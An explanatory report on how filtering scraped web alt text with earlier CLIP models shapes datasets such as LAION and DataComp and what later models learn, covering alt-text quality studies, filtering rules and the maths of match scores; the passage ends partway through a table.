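# How filtering web captions with earlier models shapes what later models learn

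## Alt text, scraped image-text pairs and the models trained on them

Alt text is text that a web page attaches to an image to stand in for the image when a reader cannot see it. Screen readers speak it aloud to blind people, browsers display it when an image fails to load, and search engines use it to index images. Since about 2021, AI developers have also collected billions of web images with their alt text and trained models on the pairs, a use that few writers of alt text had in mind. Some of these models classify and search images, some describe them, and some generate new ones from a written request.

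Much of the collected text describes its image poorly, so developers rarely train on all of it. They use an earlier model to score how well the text and image in each pair match, then discard the lowest-scoring pairs, commonly 70 to 90% of the collection. The earlier model learned what counts as a good match from its own training data, so any bias in its scoring may pass to later models trained on the remaining pairs.

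### From a web page to a training set

The source code of a ferry company's page might contain this line:

```html
<img src="/photos/ferry-2041.jpg" alt="Red ferry leaving the harbour at dusk">
```

The `img` tag makes the browser fetch and show a picture. The tag's `src` attribute holds the picture's address, and its `alt` attribute holds the alt text. Normally, visitors who see the picture never see the alt text.

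Common Crawl may well copy this page. The non-profit has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, gives the size of a snapshot from around 2022 as 3 billion pages and 300 tebibytes. Dataset builders don't need the full pages, because Common Crawl also publishes metadata files that list each page's image tags. A script can find every tag that has alt text and record the image's address and the text. Other machines then download the images. An image and its alt text form an image-text pair, and all the pairs together, before any model has scored them, make up the pool.

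Many candidate pairs are lost while a dataset is being built. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found about 88 billion candidate pairs in the Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of them and got 16.8 billion. Removing pairs that classifiers flagged as sexual or abusive left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of images in standard tests left 13.1 billion. They randomly sampled 12.8 billion of these to form their pool, CommonPool.

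The filter model then takes in the ferry photograph and its sentence and returns one number, the match score. (Researchers call this number the CLIP score or "image-text alignment", which has nothing to do with AI alignment.) Pairs that score below a cut-off are removed. If the company's web designer had typed "book now" instead of the sentence about the harbour, the same photograph might have been dropped. LAION-5B started as a pool of about 50 billion pairs and lost around 90% of them, mostly at this step.

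The dataset builders publish a list of image addresses, texts and scores without the images, so anyone who wants to train on the list has to download the images again. A successor model is trained only on the pairs that the filter model kept.

### How CLIP learns from pairs

Most of the well-known open datasets were filtered with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier attempts to learn from web captions. One group trained a network to predict which words occur in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photographs, and another extended this to short phrases. CLIP has the easier task of picking out which caption in a group belongs to which image, without having to produce the caption itself.

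It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, and both lists have the same length (several hundred numbers), so that one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the ferry photograph's was (2, 1, 2), the harbour sentence's was (1, 2, 2) and that of the words "book now" was (1, −2, 2). Each has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. The photograph and the sentence score (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.89. The photograph and "book now" score (2 − 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.44, so the sentence is the better match. Real scores are much lower, and LAION's builders kept English pairs scoring 0.28 or higher.

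Training is contrastive, meaning that CLIP learns by telling true pairs from false ones. It takes a batch of $N$ pairs, computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$, and adjusts both encoders to bring down this loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text $i$, out of all the images. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, sets how large a lead in probability a small lead in similarity produces. With the two texts above and $\tau = 0.1$, the ferry photograph's own sentence gets a probability of 0.99, and its term adds about 0.01 to the sum.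 If the two similarities were swapped, the term would grow to about 4.5, and the encoders would have to change to reduce it.

CLIP's training method needs no manual labeling, which is why it scales to hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. But this also leaves CLIP with no standard for a good caption other than the pairs themselves. A text counts as correct for an image because someone put the two together on the web and someone else collected them.

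### ImageNet as the yardstick

A trained CLIP model can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into categories without training on labelled examples from the test's own training set. The user puts each category name into a stock phrase such as "a photo of a ferry", runs the phrases through the text encoder, and assigns each picture to the category whose phrase embedding is closest to the picture's embedding.

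The most important test was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes that had been computer vision's main benchmark for a decade. Before CLIP, the best zero-shot accuracy on it was 11.5%. OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2%. ImageNet accuracy was therefore the obvious way to show that an open copy was as good as the original, and Schuhmann and colleagues validated their data this way.

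There was also a decent statistical case for using ImageNet accuracy to judge models. Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 38 tasks, from satellite pictures to slides of cancerous tissue, and ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with average performance across them. But its correlation with performance on individual tasks varied widely and was negative for some.

ImageNet accuracy is an even less reliable guide to who or what a model gets wrong. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran 194 public models on UrbanCars, a test that pastes cars onto misleading backgrounds beside misleading objects. They recorded each model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%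 and 31.2%. Across all 194 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.27. A developer who chooses a filter by its effect on ImageNet accuracy therefore learns very little about failures of this kind.

### From OpenAI's CLIP to DataComp-1B

OpenAI published the CLIP model but never the 400 million pairs it was trained on. Outsiders know little about those pairs except that the company collected them with 500,000 search queries. To build a public alternative, the non-profit group LAION scraped its own pairs, scored them with CLIP, and released the 400 million highest-scoring ones in 2021 as LAION-400M. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion are in English (the part most people use, known as LAION-2B) and 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages. The software could not identify the language of the remaining 1.27 billion, whose captions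 are often names of products and places.

In 2023 Gadre and colleagues turned the making of such sets into a competition. All entrants use the same training recipe. In the filtering track they also get a fixed pool, and the only thing they can change is which pairs to keep; a second track lets them bring in data from other sources. The strongest of the organisers' own entries became DataComp-1B, with 1.4 billion pairs. The organisers also compared it with its predecessors by training the same CLIP architecture on each set with the same amount of computation:

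| Training set | Year | Pairs | How the builders chose the pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpublished set | 2021 | 400 million | 500,000 search queries | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million | OpenAI's CLIP | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2022 | 2.3 billion | OpenAI's CLIP | 73.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | OpenAI's CLIP, plus likeness to ImageNet photographs | 79.2% |

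Training on all of CommonPool, unfiltered, gave 72.3%. Discarding nearly nine in ten pairs added 6.9 percentage points, which helps explain why filtering caught on. Some of that gain is less surprising because DataComp-1B's second filter kept only images that resembled ImageNet's.

Besides scoring how well captions match images, CLIP underlies other filters used on these datasets. LAION's detector for pornographic images and the one used to clean CommonPool both work on CLIP embeddings. LAION also selected a subset of 120 million attractive images with a predictor that applies a simple formula to CLIP embeddings. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, trained on LAION-2B, a high-resolution subset and the attractive subset. To enter the attractive subset, an image had to pass two CLIP-based filters, one for how well it matched its caption and one for its looks.

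OpenAI's documentation for CLIP put any deployed use out of scope, and Schuhmann and colleagues advised using LAION-5B for academic research only. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?* that filtering a product's training data is a deployed use, and that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were trained on such data, each have tens of millions of users. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after an investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, and later released a cleaned version as Re-LAION.

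### Which sets current models use

Researchers still use these datasets, both to replicate CLIP and to study training methods. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most community replications of CLIP rely on open data, and LAION is the most common source. The experiments in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) use LAION-400M and DataComp, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent chooses pairs from DataComp's smallest pool.

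Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models, which between them draw on 24 training sets. These include DFN, whose builders trained a network specially for filtering, and Google's WebLI, which has 10 billion pairs in 109 languages and was used to train the SigLIP 2 models of 2025. MetaCLIP is the exception, because its builders select pairs by matching and balancing the texts against a list of terms, without a filter model's score. The language models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) learn about images from a recent MetaCLIP set.

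Image generators show most clearly how an old filter continues to affect training data. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose developers removed duplicates and AI-made images but chose not to filter further for quality, because they wanted broad coverage. Yet 1.19 billion of their roughly 3 billion images come from Re-LAION, so more than a third of the collection had already been selected using CLIP. Alt text itself matters less than it used to. When an image has both an original caption and machine-written ones, training uses the machine-written ones 80% of the time.

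*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) presents another generator, whose training images came from LAION-2B, the similar COYO-700M and two smaller sets. Heavy filtering, again partly by match score, left 137 million pairs. A newer model rewrote the captions of the LAION and COYO images. The original captions were kept as alternatives, mainly so that the generator would still respond to web phrases like "4k", but only if their match scores were high. Rewriting captions changes the text that a later model is trained on, but it doesn't restore images that were filtered out because of their original captions.

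*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public-sector model that departs further from CLIP than most. It converts images into codes with a component trained only to reconstruct pixels. Its developers keep informative source captions and, for selected sources, regenerate missing or repetitive ones. By default, they also keep each dataset publisher's filtering decisions, so CLIP-based filtering can affect even a model that has no CLIP component. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of the leading closed systems, because their makers do not publish their training data.

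### The chain of claims

The suspicion that a filter model passes on its preferences to later models depends on a sequence of five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and if one fails, the claims after it are weaker.

1. Alt text often does not describe its image. If nearly all of it did, a filter would have little to remove and could do little harm.

2. The match score reflects the filter model's own training. A low score can mean a useless text. It can also mean a perfectly good text, in a language or about a subject that CLIP seldom met.

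3. Pass rates therefore differ between groups. A pass rate is the share of a group's pairs in the pool that the filter keeps, whether the group is one of people, languages or things. Hong and colleagues confined their audit to this claim.

4. The selection changes the successor model. Unequal pass rates might wash out in training, if enough examples survive. To show inheritance one has to show that a trait would be weaker or absent had another filter, or none, sorted the same pool, and that means training more than once. At DataComp's largest scale a single run takes 81 hours on 512 graphics processors.

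5. The change reaches value-relevant behaviour, that is, outputs in which the treatment of people is at stake, such as how a model describes, depicts, ranks or flags them. A successor model that confuses two kinds of ferry has inherited something, but nobody is the worse for it.

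## What people write in alt text, and why

The first of the five claims is that alt text often does not describe its image. People put several kinds of text in the alt attribute, and papers on image-text models tend to call all of them captions. The ferry company might attach any of these to its photograph:

| Kind of text | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Stands in for the picture when a reader cannot see it | Red ferry leaving the harbour at dusk |
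| Caption | Adds something to a picture that the reader can see | The *Marit* on her last crossing before the bridge opened |
| Search or sales text | Brings visitors and buyers to the page | Cheap island ferry tickets, book online, best price |

Only the description would let a blind reader picture the scene. The caption is written for someone who can already see the ferry, and the sales text could equally accompany a photograph of the ticket office.

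The alt attribute entered HTML, the language of web pages, in 1995, originally for people whose browsers showed no pictures or who preferred not to load them. The specification did not mention visually impaired users until late 1997, according to *It's almost like they're trying to hide it* (Gleason, Carrington and colleagues, 2019). Search engines also use alt text to rank pages, so site owners may have a reason other than accessibility to write it.

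### How many images have alt text

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, has run error-detecting software on the home pages of a million popular websites every year since 2019. The share of images without alt text fell from 33.6% in the first survey (WebAIM, 2019) to 21.6% in 2024 and 18.5% in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025). The average page had 36.7 images in 2019 and more by 2025, so the number without alt text fell only slightly, from 12.3 to 11 per page.

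*The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found an average of 66.6 images per home page in its February 2026 survey. More than one in four of these images had alt text that was missing, repetitive or questionable. Repetitive alt text copies the text next to the image, and questionable alt text is a file name or a word like "image" or "blank".

These figures overstate how much useful alt text a scraper would find. Software can recognise a file name but not whether a sentence fits its picture. WebAIM also doesn't count an empty alt attribute as missing, because page authors use one to make screen readers skip a decorative image, but a scraper gets no text from an empty attribute or a missing one.

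Other estimates depend heavily on the sites studied. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) cites studies of large commercial and news sites in which the share of described images rose from about 40% in 2006 to 72% in 2018. *Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp) puts the share for the whole web at under 40%.

Alt text is much less common where volunteers and ordinary users supply the images. *Characterizing Image Accessibility on Wikipedia across Languages* (Kreiss, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) analysed an August 2020 snapshot of Wikipedia in 108 languages. About half the images had a visible caption, but on average only 10% had alt text. The figure was 11% in English, 20% in German and 25% in French. More than 40% of the English articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as their best had no alt text on any image.

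About 90% of the Wikipedia images had a third kind of text, a general summary stored with the image file. The summary describes what the picture shows and gives facts such as its date. A scraper that reads only alt attributes would miss it.

Twitter introduced alt text for users' pictures in 2016, but users had to turn it on in the accessibility settings. Gleason and colleagues sampled tweets on five days in June 2018 and found descriptions on 1,144 of 1.09 million tweets with images, or 0.1%. Of the fifty most-followed accounts, three had ever used the feature. One was Twitter's own, which had described images in 5 of the 44 picture tweets it had posted since the feature launched. The researchers also reconstructed the tweets that 94 blind users would have received in one day. Only 4.6% of the tweets with pictures had a description, even though these users presumably followed accounts that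 were more likely than most to describe their pictures.

*Alt-Text with Context* (Srivatsan, Florez and colleagues, 2023) reports that four years later, after Twitter had made the feature widely available, as many as 98% of images still had no alt text. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that making the feature more visible increased its use somewhat from a very low base.

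### How well alt text describes the picture

People have to judge the quality of alt text, so the samples are much smaller. Gleason and colleagues graded 1,000 tweets with alt text on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "great", and 62.6% got one of the two lower grades. One account posted a photograph of a class with the words "Trailering training class in Henderson yesterday" and repeated those words in the alt text. They graded this "somewhat relevant" because a blind reader would already have heard the same words in the tweet. Alt text graded "great" described a dog called Styx sitting in front of a tree hung with plastic Easter eggs.

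Many of the poor texts came from a few automated accounts that posted maps, memes or links to blog articles. The researchers removed 19 such accounts and graded another 1,000 tweets, of which 83% were good or great. Srivatsan and colleagues found something similar in their collection of 371,270 images with user-written alt text. They checked roughly 136 by hand, and 86% contained some literal description. Most of the rest had too little detail or used the field as a second caption.

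The results for Wikipedia were far worse. Kreiss and colleagues asked 100 sighted people to each rate four alt texts, from a set of 30, in the context of their articles. Only two of the 30 consistently got good ratings, and about half averaged below 3 out of 5. Thirty texts are too few to estimate a rate for all of Wikipedia, but they show that the existence of alt text is weak evidence of a useful description.

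The difference probably depends largely on who fills in the field. Gleason and colleagues drew their tweets from only 71 users, all of whom had turned on a setting labelled as for the visually impaired. On Wikipedia, software sometimes fills it in. The template for picture galleries in German articles copies the visible caption into the alt text, so a screen reader user hears it twice. In Polish, Chechen and Slovenian articles, fewer than 10% of alt texts are unique, compared with about 80% in most languages, and a text shared by many pictures is unlikely to describe each of them.

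Kreiss and colleagues also looked for a simple rule for identifying useful alt text automatically. Longer texts tended to get better ratings, but there was no clear minimum length, and raters did not always mark down a text for repeating the article. A dataset builder therefore can't reliably select useful alt text by discarding any that is short or repeats the article, which helps explain the appeal of a filter model that also processes the image.

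Even people who are willing to write alt text do so inconsistently. Gleason and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had described images on Twitter. Twelve meant to do it every time, but the human users in the sample described about half of their pictures. They skipped the others because they were in a hurry, forgot, or didn't know what to include. Half knew of no blind followers. One ran a meme account whose alt text gave the punchline but didn't describe the picture. This is arguably a fair way to share a joke, but it makes a poor image-text pair.

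### What blind readers want described

Blind readers say that how good an image description is depends on why they are reading it. In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 people who are blind or have low vision about images on sites including news, shopping, dating, employment and social media. The details they wanted varied with the kind of site and with what surrounded the image. A rater who compares a text with its picture assumes instead that some descriptions are better than others whatever the reader's purpose.

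*Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl, Verma and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up also with 28 people, kept the image the same and varied where readers found it and what they hoped to learn. When the image showed a bazaar, readers of a news story wanted to know about the bazaar, and shoppers wanted details of the shirts on sale there. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) tested the idea with machine-written descriptions. Its browser extension sent GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, either a picture alone or a picture with relevant text from its web page. Given only the picture from a furniture shop's page, the model described an elegant room with a velvet-like sofa. Given the page's text as well, it focused on the sofa and correctly called the fabric chenille. Twelve blind and low-vision participants rated the descriptions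 that used page text higher for quality and relevance.

Official guidance, as Bennett and colleagues summarise it, is that alt text should give the most important information in the image that the surrounding text does not already provide. If the ferry company's page had the heading "Our red ferry", a conscientious writer might shorten the alt text to "Leaving the harbour at dusk". This works on the page, but a scraper takes the image and alt text without the heading, so the resulting pair never mentions a ferry. Some good alt text therefore makes a poor training pair, and a low match score for that pair would be accurate.

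Descriptions of people are harder still, because there is no agreement on when to mention race, gender or disability. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The first author recruited them through activist groups, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most. When identity was the topic of conversation, nineteen wanted to know what people looked like. Smaller groups wanted to know how films and advertisements represent people like them, or who they were talking to.

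They were also wary. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, usually by guessing their race or gender wrong, and 13 said it had seriously affected them. Several worried that naming race or gender in every description would draw more attention to it than sighted viewers give it. Others wanted it included every time because they believed blind people should get the same information as sighted people.

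This also affects how the participants describe their own photographs. Twenty-one of them regularly posted photographs with descriptions. Nearly all of these mentioned actions and clothes, and 17 mentioned things like white canes and guide dogs. Only three stated their race, gender and disabilities, and only now and then. The others assumed that their friends knew what they looked like. Most said they would consider adding these details if the picture accompanied a talk or post about identity.

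If other writers behave similarly, alt text will leave out race and gender for most everyday pictures of people and include them when the picture is about race or gender. A model trained on images and their alt text would then learn the words for a group disproportionately from pictures where the writer thought the group worth mentioning. The interviews can't show how large this effect is, since they cover 25 people and their social media posts.

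### Alt text written for search engines and shops

According to Buschek and Thorp, most alt text in the training sets was not written with blind readers in mind. They investigated LAION-5B for Knowing Machines, a research project on how AI systems are trained, and counted the image-text pairs from its largest sources. Pinterest, where users collect pictures, supplied nearly 155 million. Shopify, which hosts online shops, supplied 140 million, and SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, supplied 72 million.

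These sites have so much alt text for different reasons. Pinterest shows users a saved picture's alt text as its caption, so people learned to write alt text before saving their pictures. Shop owners on Shopify write it to rank higher on Google. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with the words on each slide.

Buschek and Thorp contrast "Garden center worker selling potted flower", which describes its picture, with "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", a product name followed by a brand. They argue that most alt text is like the second example, aimed more at algorithms than at people. Their counts do not establish this, because the three sites together account for about 6% of LAION-5B and the investigation gives no figure for commercial text in the rest. They also looked at pairs that CLIP had already selected, and the pool it selected from may have had a different mix.

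The sunglasses example is also less of a problem for training than for accessibility. A shop that wants its page to appear in searches for heart-shaped sunglasses has good reason to name the object and its shape. Both are visible in the picture, so a model could learn something from the text, though nothing about who, if anyone, is wearing the sunglasses, or where. Commercial writing tends to describe the item for sale in specific terms and leave out the rest of the picture.

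### Alt text written by AI

Software has been writing some alt text for years. In 2017, Facebook described an early system that listed the objects it detected in a picture, and Srivatsan and colleagues note that such lists fall short of good practice. Users still have mixed opinions of later systems. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), one blind participant praised the descriptions on Facebook and Instagram but wasn't sure whether AI had written them. Another said never to rely on automatic descriptions, after Facebook described their photograph of a puppy in someone's lap as a child and a cat.

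Much of the evidence against machine-written descriptions is old. *MemeBuddy* (2026) states that both human and AI descriptions are often sparse or poorly suited to readers' needs, but the studies it cites for this date from 2016 to 2019. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 blind and low-vision people used an app for two weeks to describe their surroundings and rated their satisfaction with its descriptions at 2.76 out of 5 on average. The app used a Microsoft image-analysis model that newer models have long surpassed.

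More recent models can write better alt text than people who don't know the subject. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) asked 12 university accessibility staff to describe figures from research papers, with and without ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. The staff worked faster with it, and 11 experts in the papers' field rated the descriptions written with it higher. The figures were charts and diagrams, which are harder for a non-specialist to describe than a holiday photograph.

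It is much less clear how much of the web's alt text AI now writes. WebAIM's software doesn't identify who or what wrote a text, but it does show a recent drop in questionable or repetitive alt text, from 14.6% of images with alt text in 2024 to 13.4% in 2025. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* puts the 2026 figure at 10.8%. AI tools that replace file names with sentences would produce a drop like this, but so would better publishing software or new legal duties. The drop is therefore not a reliable measure of AI use.

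Whether a person or a model wrote the alt text hardly matters for older datasets such as CommonPool, whose web snapshots end in 2022, before tools like ChatGPT could describe images for the general public. In a pool scraped today, one model may have written the alt text that another model scores.

### Who writes alt text that a filter can keep

A filter can only choose among texts that people or programs have supplied. Few people write careful descriptions, but when Twitter users made the effort, their texts averaged about 40 tokens (word pieces), compared with 10 in Conceptual Captions, an earlier training set made from cleaned-up alt text. Expertise doesn't seem to help much. Raees and colleagues cite audits in which only about 5% of publications in human-computer interaction, a field that studies accessibility, had valid alt text.

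Businesses and large platforms supply far more alt text. Shops publish enormous numbers of pictures and earn money when a search engine can identify what is in them. Greater care doesn't explain the difference. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, the average shopping home page had 71 accessibility errors of all kinds, compared with 37 for the average government page. But a filter requires much less than a blind reader does, only some words that match something visible, and a product name often provides them. Pictures of products are therefore likely to have plenty of usable text, while a picture of a street scene or a family party may have none, or only a caption meant for people who were there.

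Alt text also varies by language, though languages don't fall into a simple order. English home pages averaged 40 accessibility errors in the same survey, Russian ones 85 and Korean ones 86, but most of those errors have nothing to do with images. On Wikipedia, English does worse than German or French. More than half of the images in the Chechen edition have alt text, but fewer than one in ten of those texts is unique, so a filter has few distinct descriptions to choose from.

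None of these studies had people rate a random sample of alt text from the whole web, so the share that describes its image is unknown. A modest version of the first claim is still safe, that plenty of alt text is repetitive, promotional or about something other than what the picture shows. The larger loss happens before filtering, because images with no alt text never enter the pool and so aren't counted in pass rates.

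## How a model scores captions, and what the score measures

A pool of scraped pairs mixes careful descriptions with product names, slide text and file names. Dataset builders have to sort billions of these pairs using only the image and its text. The usual rule takes three steps and a few lines of code, but what the resulting match score measures is much less obvious. The second of the five claims, that the score reflects the filter model's own training, depends on what it measures.

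### The filtering rule

The software shrinks the image, crops it to a central square and passes it to CLIP's image encoder. It cuts the text to the first 77 tokens and passes it to the text encoder. It then compares the two resulting embeddings to get the match score, and deletes the pair if the score is below a cut-off.

LAION's builders set the cut-off at 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B, both times scoring the pairs with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models that OpenAI released. For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues used the larger ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30% of pairs, which put their cut-off at 0.243. Each model has its own scale, so this lower number doesn't mean the filter was more lenient than LAION's. With ViT-B/32, the top 30% of the same pool starts at 0.281.

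The table applies the three cut-offs to the ferry photograph with three different texts. The scores are invented.

| Text | ViT-B/32 score | ViT-L/14 score | LAION-400M (0.3) | LAION-2B (0.28) | DataComp, top 30% (0.243) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ferry leaving the harbour at dusk | 0.32 | 0.28 | keep | keep | keep |
| Cheap island ferry tickets, book online, best price | 0.29 | 0.25 | drop | keep | keep |
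| DSC_2041.jpg | 0.19 | 0.13 | drop | drop | drop |

In practice, scores lie close together. With ViT-B/32, the top tenth of DataComp's pool starts at 0.325 and the bottom tenth ends at 0.193, so four pairs in five fall within a range of 0.13. Scores are even closer together near the cut-off, so lowering it from 0.281 to 0.263 lets in another tenth of the pool. Anything that shifts scores by one or two hundredths can therefore change whether many pairs are kept.

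### Classifiers and graders

Some developers use a classifier in place of the match score. They collect examples of good pairs and of ordinary web pairs, train a model to tell the two apart, and keep the pairs in the pool that the model rates most similar to the good examples. The choice of good examples defines quality, so a classifier given stock photographs as its good examples would favour pairs that look like them.

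*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) presents a classifier and compares it with two other kinds of filter, DFN and MLM-Filter. DFN is a CLIP model with further training. MLM-Filter is a language model that accepts images and gives each image-text pair four grades, including one for how well the text matches the image and one for how well the text is written.

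In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash give each of 5,000 image-caption pairs a single grade from 1 to 10 and explain it. They reviewed the results by hand and trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to imitate them. The small model then graded 20,000 web pairs, and the researchers kept the 3,500 or so that got at least a 9. To test the selection, they trained one captioning model on those pairs and an identical one on all 20,000. Gemini compared the two models' captions for 500 new images and preferred the first model's 59.4% of the time. But Gemini had also supplied the original grades, so the result partly measures how well the small model had learned Gemini's preferences.

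The grades also agreed with CLIP's match scores, which averaged 0.27 for pairs graded 1 to 3 and 0.32 for pairs graded 9 or 10. Toibazar and colleagues take this as a sign that the grades are sound. The agreement also suggests that replacing CLIP with a grader would change the selection less than one might expect, though a grader that gives its reasons is easier to check.

### Why nearly everyone filters

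Filtering by match score works, at least by the usual tests. Gadre and colleagues compared several rules on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs:

| Rule | Share of pool kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| English text of reasonable length, image of reasonable size | 23% | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| Text contains the name of an ImageNet class | 25% | 56.1% | 46.6% |
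| Image resembles ImageNet photographs | 23% | 57.2% | 47.6% |
| LAION-2B's rule (English, 0.28 or higher) | 10% | 55.3% | 50.1% |
| Top 30% by match score | 30% | 57.8% | 52.9% |
| Top 30% by match score, and image resembles ImageNet photographs | 11% | 63.1% | 53.7% |

Each model trained on the same number of examples, so those with smaller sets were trained on each pair several times. Random subsets never did better than the whole pool, so having fewer pairs was not an advantage in itself. On the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, keeping the top 30% by match score raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 76.4% and the average from 62.1% to 65.0%. Among filtering rules used alone, the match score gave the best average at every scale where the researchers tried it.

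The advantage of filtering depends on the training budget. When the researchers trained ten times longer on their smallest pool, of 12.8 million pairs, the unfiltered data gave 10.2% on ImageNet, while the 30% of pairs that ViT-L/14 scored highest gave 8.8%. On a pool ten times larger, filtering still helped after the longer training. The top 30% by ViT-B/32 gave 43.6%, compared with 37.0% for the unfiltered data.

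Every time OpenAI's CLIP decides whether to keep or drop a pair, it passes on a little of what it learned from its own unpublished training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) objects that experiments that filter with CLIP therefore mix up two benefits, choosing data well and indirectly reusing the filter model's knowledge. It proposes instead a CLIP model that filters its own training data as it learns. If the objection is right, filtered data is cleaner but also carries some of what the filter model learned, as the second claim predicts.

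### What the score estimates

We can derive what CLIP's training pushes the match score towards. Let $p(t\mid i)$ be the probability that text $t$ accompanies image $i$ in the filter model's training data, and $p(t)$ the probability of that text over all images. In training, CLIP receives an image $i$ and $N$ texts. One came with the image, so it is a draw from $p(t\mid i)$, and the others came with other images, so they are draws from $p(t)$.

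Before looking at the texts, each is equally likely to be the real one. If text $j$ is the real one, the probability of getting this particular set of texts is $p(t_j\mid i)$ times $p(t_k)$ for every other text $k$. Dividing by the product of all the $p(t_k)$, which is the same whichever text is real, leaves the ratio $r_j = p(t_j\mid i)/p(t_j)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{text } j \text{ is the real one})=\frac{r_j}{\sum_{k} r_k}$$

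CLIP's own estimate of this probability has the same form, with $e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$ in place of $r_j$, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity and $\tau$ the temperature. The training loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, which means that $e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$ has to be proportional to $r_j$. Since $p(t\mid i)/p(t)$ equals $p(i,t)/(p(i)\,p(t))$, taking logarithms gives

$$s(i,t)\approx\tau\left[\log\frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)}+c\right]$$

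The fraction compares how often the image and text occur together with how often they would if web pages paired images and texts at random. Statisticians call its logarithm pointwise mutual information. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for SigLIP, which trains with a different loss, so the result isn't specific to CLIP.

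Half of CLIP's loss concerns finding the text for an image, and it allows the offset $c$ to differ between images. The other half concerns finding the image for a text, and it allows $c$ to differ between texts. A perfectly trained model would satisfy both halves, which is only possible if $c$ is the same for all pairs, but real models fall short of that.

Small differences in score matter because the temperature in trained CLIP models is close to 0.01. The gap of 0.02 between LAION's two cut-offs therefore corresponds to a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, in the ratio.

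The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, well written or useful. Accuracy affects the score only because people mostly pair pictures of ferries with texts about ferries. The probabilities also describe the filter model's training data, while the pair being scored comes from other data. Uchiyama and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the same ratios hold there. A high score therefore means that the pair resembles associations the filter model has already learned, so it reflects familiarity as well as accuracy.

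### Familiar isn't the same as common

The formula doesn't imply that rare words get low scores. Suppose a filter model's training set has a million image-caption pairs, and 1,000 of the pictures show ferries. The counts in the table are invented, and it uses single words, whereas CLIP would compare whole texts.

| Word | Texts with it among the 1,000 ferry pictures | Texts with it among all 1,000,000 | Ratio |
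|---|---|---|---|
| photo | 50 | 50,000 | 1 |
| boat | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| ferry | 600 | 1,200 | 500 |
| ferje (Norwegian) | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| lautta (Finnish) | 0 | 0 | none |

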